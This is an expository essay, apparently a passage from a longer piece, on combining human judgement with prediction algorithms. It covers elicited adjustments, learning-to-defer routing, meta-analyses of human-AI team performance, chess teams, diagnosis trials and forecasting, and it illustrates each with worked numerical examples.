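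| Effect of local events | Error in her guess | Her full forecast | Her adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | +30 | 160 | +30 |
| +30 | −30 | 100 | +30 |
| −30 | +30 | 100 | −30 |
| −30 | −30 | 40 | −30 |

If all four combinations are equally likely, she forecasts 100 in half of all weeks, and in those weeks the algorithm cannot determine whether events will raise or lower sales. The algorithm alone is off by 30 units every week. It can reduce the average error to 15 units if it receives her full forecast, and to zero if it receives her adjustment instead.

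The advantage arises because her error is random. If she always guessed regular sales 30 units too high, the algorithm could learn to subtract 30 from her forecasts and recover the effect of events exactly. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves in simplified mathematical models that, when human error is random, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions than asking for the full forecast.

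Asking the manager for an adjustment also avoids naive advice weighting, because she doesn't have to average two forecasts. But she must know what information the algorithm already uses. If it already accounts for the shop's advertised discounts and she adds 20 units for one of them, the final forecast counts that discount twice. She may also exaggerate her adjustment if she expects the algorithm to scale it down.

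The algorithm can learn from an adviser's past adjustments how much weight to give new ones, but it may then give too little weight to rare facts. If half of her usual adjustments turn out to be guesswork, it may learn to halve them all, including one based on a signed order. She could avoid this by reporting the order itself, so that the algorithm can treat it differently from a hunch.

An algorithm can also use people's judgement more selectively, only in the groups of indistinguishable cases that Alur and colleagues look for.

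### Each case goes to one of them

Routing saves labour because the person does not have to look at every case. The simplest rule keeps cases on which the model is confident and sends her the rest, as in the example with Beth. *Learning to defer* is a more general method. A system learns from past cases which of the two is likelier to be right, and sends a case to the person if

P(person right | recorded details) > P(model right | recorded details) + c,

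where c is the gain in accuracy needed to justify her time.

Take a hospital where the model has long records for regular patients but short ones for new patients, whom the physician interviews at length. Its past cases look like this:

| Patients | Number | Model right | Physician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, model confident | 50 | 47 | 40 |
| New, model confident | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Regular, model unsure | 20 | 13 | 11 |
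| New, model unsure | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 76 |

The model is right on 63 of the 70 patients it is confident about (90%) and on 18 of the 30 it is unsure about (60%). The physician is also right on 18 of those 30, so sending her the unsure cases leaves the total correct at 81. If c is zero, learning to defer sends her the new patients instead, including those the model is confident about, and the total rises to 47 + 18 + 13 + 7 = 85.

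But the model is also confidently wrong about three regular patients. Suppose each of them has told the physician something that gives her the right answer. Nothing in their records distinguishes them from the other 47, so the system leaves all 50 to the model. Routing by confidence misses them for the same reason, and the physician never gets the chance to correct the model's mistakes.

The system also needs the physician's past decisions on every kind of patient, and those decisions may stop reflecting how accurate the physician is. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), standard learning to defer treats people as "static oracles", although help from an AI can make them more accurate on the cases they receive.

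*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested routing with people who could find information that the AI lacked. Participants recruited online could search the web while judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, could not search the web, and the researchers calibrated its predictions.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's prediction. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. They did worse than the AI when it put the chance below 33% or above 69%. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave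 a statement a 95% chance of being true.

The researchers used these results to design a routing rule. The AI decided when its prediction was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest, a little under half of all statements. A second group of participants then tried this and several other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see every prediction and decide | 72.3% |
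| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Routing, people do not see the AI's prediction for each statement | 74.7% |
| Routing, people see the prediction | 74.9% |

*The accuracy of the AI alone is calculated from its calibrated predictions.*

Routing with predictions beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points (p < .001). Showing people the predictions on the statements they received made no significant difference. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same statement.

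The researchers also estimated that the best possible decisions based on the AI's predictions and people's reported probabilities would be 75.3% accurate. Asking people to report to the AI could therefore have improved accuracy over routing by at most about 0.4 percentage points. People's reports did not detectably improve accuracy on the statements that the AI handled alone.

Letting people judge a statement themselves whenever they felt certain would probably not have helped either. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. But these participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% chance, so they may have missed information that a longer search would have found. A physician who has already heard the decisive fact from her patient doesn't need to search for it.

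Agarwal and colleagues later estimated how much routing would help with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. Without web access, the model was right 80.4% of the time, and the best routing rule would add about 0.7 percentage points. With web access, it was right 86.4% of the time, and the gain would fall to 0.4 points, although the rule would still send 13.9% of the statements to people. These estimates are projections from how people behaved in 2024, not results from a new experiment.

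Routing works only if some feature of the case indicates whether the person or the AI will do better. In the study that combined answers by confidence across diverse tasks, the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of 1,886 items. Perfect routing could therefore have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, counting people's lucky guesses, but relying on confidence raised it by only 0.4 points.

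The researchers then used the AI's two leading answers to help people with items on which the AI had low confidence. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, not from catching the AI's mistakes.

### Which arrangement suits which knowledge

When experts read the same evidence differently from a model, as the physicians did with the written cases, collecting the expert and model judgements separately and combining them with a formula is a good choice. The formula can be tested on past cases, and no expert has to know when she is right. Routing suits an adviser who is skilled with a recognizable kind of case, such as new patients with short records. The recorded details must contain some sign that identifies these cases, but the adviser does not have to explain how she reaches her answers.

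A fact that the model lacks is best reported directly, provided that the adviser or the model can estimate its effect. A shop manager can estimate the effect of a large order, but a physician may find it much harder to say how many percentage points of risk to add for a patient who has nobody at home.

To act on facts like that, she needs the power to stop or change the decision, even when the model's confidence is high. In the example with new and regular patients, the hospital could let her take back any case from the model. If she did so only for the three regular patients whose answers she knew, the total would rise from 85 to 88. If she also wrongly overruled the model on seven others, the total would fall to 81, the same as the model alone.

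## What results across many studies show, and what stronger models change

Most of the experiments described so far tested one task with one or two models, so their results may depend on the task. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments. They screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept the 74 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

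### The average loss

Some of the experiments measured accuracy, others errors or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average joint score − average baseline score) / standard deviation of participants' scores,

with a small correction for small samples. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that the joint decisions were 2.3 points worse than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

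Compared with the better of the person and the AI, the two together had a g of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The supplement to the paper also gives the other two gains:

| | Comparisons | Gain over human | Gain over model | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | +0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
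| Making decisions | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creating content | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

*Values of g. The researchers estimated each column separately, which is why the last two figures for "AI better alone" differ slightly.*

People's contribution, measured as the gain over the AI alone, was positive on average, but its interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62. MIT Sloan's press release, *Humans and AI* (2024), overstates the result in saying that teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own". In the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, the joint decision beat the AI alone 165 times, or 52% of the time.

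This average mixes two different situations. Where people alone outperformed the AI, they could have beaten it by ignoring it, so a large gain over the model is unsurprising. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the AI alone did better, and people made its results worse by about half a standard deviation. As models improve, more tasks will move into this second group.

The gain of 0.46 over the better party is more interesting, because people could not have achieved it by following the AI on a random share of their disagreements. That would have put the joint score between the two separate scores. So people who were better than the AI must have had some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that being good at a task also makes people good at judging when to trust themselves. But the split compares different tasks, which may also differ in other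 ways.

The gain for creating content was not significantly different from zero, although it was significantly better than the result for decisions. The researchers suggest that writing or designing an image combines work that people do well with routine work that an AI can take over. Sharing the work with an AI doesn't always help, though. In one experiment, summaries that people edited from an AI's draft were rated 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's unedited summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote themselves.

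Showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the gain over the better party. The average gain was −0.12 in the experiments that showed confidence and −0.29 in those that did not. This agrees with the 2020 income experiment, where showing confidence changed people's reliance without detectably improving their decisions. Explanations made no significant difference to the gain either.

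The size of these effects is less reliable than their direction, because g depends on how long each test was. The experiments used between 15 and 500 images. If people are right about 70% of the time, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points on 15 images and 2 points on 500. A 2-point drop in accuracy could therefore produce a g of −0.17 in the short test and almost −1 in the long one.

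### What the participants knew

The losses could mean that people interfere with good models, or that researchers chose tasks on which people had nothing to add. Knowing how many experiments gave people information that the model lacked would help distinguish these explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues recorded the type of task and AI, whether participants were experts, and whether they saw explanations or confidence scores, but not whether they had such information. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't count these experiments or compare them with the rest.

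Probably few of these studies gave people information that the AI lacked. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that all 370 comparisons came from laboratory or online experiments. The tasks they list from ten of the papers include classifying product reviews, screening X-rays of baggage, sorting recyclables and answering law-school admission questions. On most of the listed tasks, the person and the AI seem to have judged the same text or picture. Predicting basketball games may be an exception, since a fan might know that a player is injured.

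In many workplaces, people have sources of information that the model lacks. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) gives the example of child-welfare workers, who hear the caller while the model has only administrative data. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* (1993) proposed that whether people or statistical models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it. Hemmer and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Sanders and Ritzman, which found that statistical forecasts could become more accurate when combined with forecasts from people who knew the context.

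Having the same inputs as the AI can explain why people added nothing, but not why they made its results worse, since they could have copied its answers. The −0.53 shows that people lost more by combining their judgement with the AI's than they gained from their extra information.

Private information would give people more to add without necessarily reducing those losses. Participants who saw photographs of houses gained more from that information than they lost. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made better diagnoses with the patient's history, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. So the choice of tasks is a good reason not to apply the average loss to every workplace, but it doesn't show that people in a particular workplace improve on their model.

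### Feedback and rare errors

Berger and colleagues attribute part of the loss to a different feature of the experiments, the lack of feedback. A typical participant judged about 30 cases in one session and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. The average gain over the better of the human or the AI alone was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but the evidence for a difference is tentative.

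The difference was larger among experiments that also explained the AI's answers, with +0.30 for those that gave feedback and −0.31 for those that did not. A person who sees both the explanation and the right answer may learn which explanations to distrust. But only 24 comparisons, from at most four papers, included both explanations and feedback, and no experiment in the set varied only feedback. The direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for other features of the experiments, one at a time.

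Feedback can teach people which cases they judge well, even though it gives them no private facts about the next case. In three experiments with data on individual answers, participants learned to follow a better AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. A physician who finds out months later, or never, what happened to a patient will have a harder time learning this.

People can also make an important contribution that average accuracy doesn't capture. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early version of the meta-analysis argued that people stay involved in high-stakes work to catch rare but serious errors. Suppose that in 1,000 cases a model makes 10 minor errors, each causing 1 unit of harm, and one disastrous error causing 100. A person who prevents the disastrous error and adds 20 minor ones lowers accuracy from 98.9% to 97.0% but reduces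 total harm from 110 units to 30.

The published paper accepts this point and recommends measures that account for how serious different errors are. But the reviewer offered no evidence that people catch the disastrous ones, which would require recognizing one bad answer among hundreds of good ones.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. The October 26, 2026 release has 171 comparisons that include the AI alone, from 54 experiments. In these, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to 0.20.

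The two collections of studies hardly overlap, so the second is close to an independent confirmation of the first. It also weakens the evidence for a hopeful trend in the first, where the average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. The second collection does not show that losses have grown, because the intervals overlap.

The new analysis does not report whether results varied with what participants knew. It also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear well after the models they test. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so the agents may have made errors that went unnoticed.

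Results were better when people and the AI did different parts of the task (p = .031), although the researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. In one example from the 2024 meta-analysis, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on particular features of a patient's case, and the AI then made the assessment. The AI was 93% accurate with this feedback and 87% accurate without it, while the therapists alone were 75% accurate.

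### Better use of old inputs, and access to new ones

A model can catch up with a human adviser in two ways. It can make better use of the inputs it already has, which removes the adviser's advantage in skill. Or it can gain new inputs, such as full medical records, web search, images or a recording of the conversation, which removes the adviser's private information. Hemmer and colleagues call these two advantages capability asymmetry and information asymmetry, respectively.

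The first change does not necessarily remove private information, as the earlier example shows, in which hospital stays depended on laboratory results, help at home and chance. Suppose a physician now interprets the results perfectly and also knows who has help at home. Her own average squared error is 1, all due to chance.

| Model | Model's error | Most she can add through skill | Most she can add through private information |
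|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only whether results are good or bad | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses the exact results | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Also knows who has help at home | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second model already makes the best possible use of the laboratory results, so only a new input can reduce its error further.

Real inputs are rarely separated so cleanly. A hospital's records might show who usually collects a patient, and a better model could use this to guess which patients have help at home. If it guessed right 75% of the time, the most the physician's private information could add would fall from 4 to 3.

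For yes-or-no decisions, private information also becomes less valuable as the model improves in other ways. Suppose a patient's remark multiplies the odds of serious illness by four. It should overturn the model's answer of "not seriously ill" only if the model was less than 80% confident, and a stronger model will exceed that confidence for more patients. In the clue model of Kong and colleagues, four private clues that are each right about 59% of the time could add 4.4 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 73.6% of the time, but only 1.8 points at 86.3% and 0.5 points at 95.8%, even though the model has learned none of the clues.

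The web-search experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggests that a better model reduces the gain from routing more than web access does. The gain was 1.6 points with GPT-4o, but the projected gain with GPT-5.6 Sol was only 0.7 points without web access and 0.4 with it. On these figures, about three-quarters of the total decline came from the better model and the rest from web access. The newer model may already have contained more of the facts that people had to look up, so their search results were less likely to add information.

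New inputs can remove an adviser's advantage even if the model gets no better at using information. If a county gave its model a transcript of each call to the child-welfare hotline, the worker would no longer be the only one with access to what the caller had said. But Hemmer and colleagues note that some information remains unavailable to a model because recording it is technically difficult or too expensive. For instance, a physician may notice how a patient walks into the room without anyone recording it.

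### Chess teams

Chess shows how computers can reduce a stronger player's advantage when skill is all that people have to offer. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers had removed much of his advantage in calculation.

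People still contributed something in 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, and were skilled at choosing which positions to examine and which program to trust. As programs improved, they made fewer mistakes for a human partner to correct. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, most games now end in draws.

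These matches were not controlled comparisons with the same program playing alone, so they do not show exactly when people stopped adding value. But the reason for the decline is clear enough. The player and the program both have the whole position and all the rules, so better calculation can replace everything the player knows about the position. The player's only extra information is about things off the board, such as whether the opponent is tired or would settle for a draw. A physician seeing a patient in person usually has more information that the model lacks than the player does.

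### Diagnosis

The diagnosis trials mostly resemble chess, since they gave the physician and the model the same written cases. In the trials by Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues, assisted physicians scored no higher than GPT-4 (first released in March 2023) alone. In the 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians also had no private facts, but they improved on models from 2024 or earlier because they made different errors from the models.

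A stronger model is likely to reduce this kind of contribution. If the model is right on 92% of cases, even a perfect adviser can add only 8 percentage points to accuracy. If it also stops making the mistakes that physicians can spot, a physician will add less than that. Studies that use written cases cannot measure what a physician would contribute after talking to a patient.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues did include private information, namely the patient's history. But a hospital could now give that history to a model that reads both text and images, so the radiologists' advantage over an AI from 2019 may not hold against a current model.

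A better test would let physicians examine real patients, give a current model the patients' full records, and score the model alone on the same patients. Physicians in the trial of an AI copilot could at least talk with someone, in simulated consultations, but the result was too imprecise to show whether they improved on the AI.

### Forecasting

Human forecasters and AIs predict the same events, so it is easy to test whether adding human forecasts improves on the best AI forecast. Human forecasts can help even if they are less accurate than the AI's.

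Suppose an AI gives 100 events a 70% chance each, and 70 of them happen. A human forecaster thinks 50 of the events are more likely than the AI says and the other 50 are less likely. If 40 of the first group and 30 of the second happen, the forecasts should be 80% and 60%. Using these forecasts reduces the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.20. If 35 events happen in each group, the human's judgments add nothing, and it is best to keep the AI's 70%.

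Byun and Wilder give a general version of this test. Exchange the roles in their formula and let A be the AI's forecast, adjusted to fit past outcomes, H the human forecast and θ the outcome. First remove from the human forecast everything that the AI's forecast predicts:

r = H − [Cov(H, A) / Var(A)] × A.

The remainder r is the part of the person's opinion that is new. Giving r the best weight reduces the squared error by Cov(r, θ)² / Var(r), which is zero only if r is uncorrelated with the outcome θ. To find that weight, the forecaster needs a record of how similar questions turned out.

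The evidence from recent models is limited. Byun and Wilder note that a 2024 study by Hewitt and others found that human and AI predictions of social-science experiments each contained information the other lacked. In Byun and Wilder's own data on such experiments, combining human predictions with those of GPT-5 or its smaller version gave a much smaller error than the AI's predictions alone. This difference exaggerates what people added, because the method adjusts the human predictions, but not the AI's, to fit the outcomes. Adjusting the AI's predictions in the same way might have removed much of the difference. Byun and Wilder's figures for future events are too doubtful to settle the question.

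Neither set of questions was designed to give people private information. A person may know more than an AI about public events because the AI's training data ended months ago, but letting the AI search the news would remove much of this advantage. A news search would not find private information, such as a large order that a shop manager has just taken by telephone.
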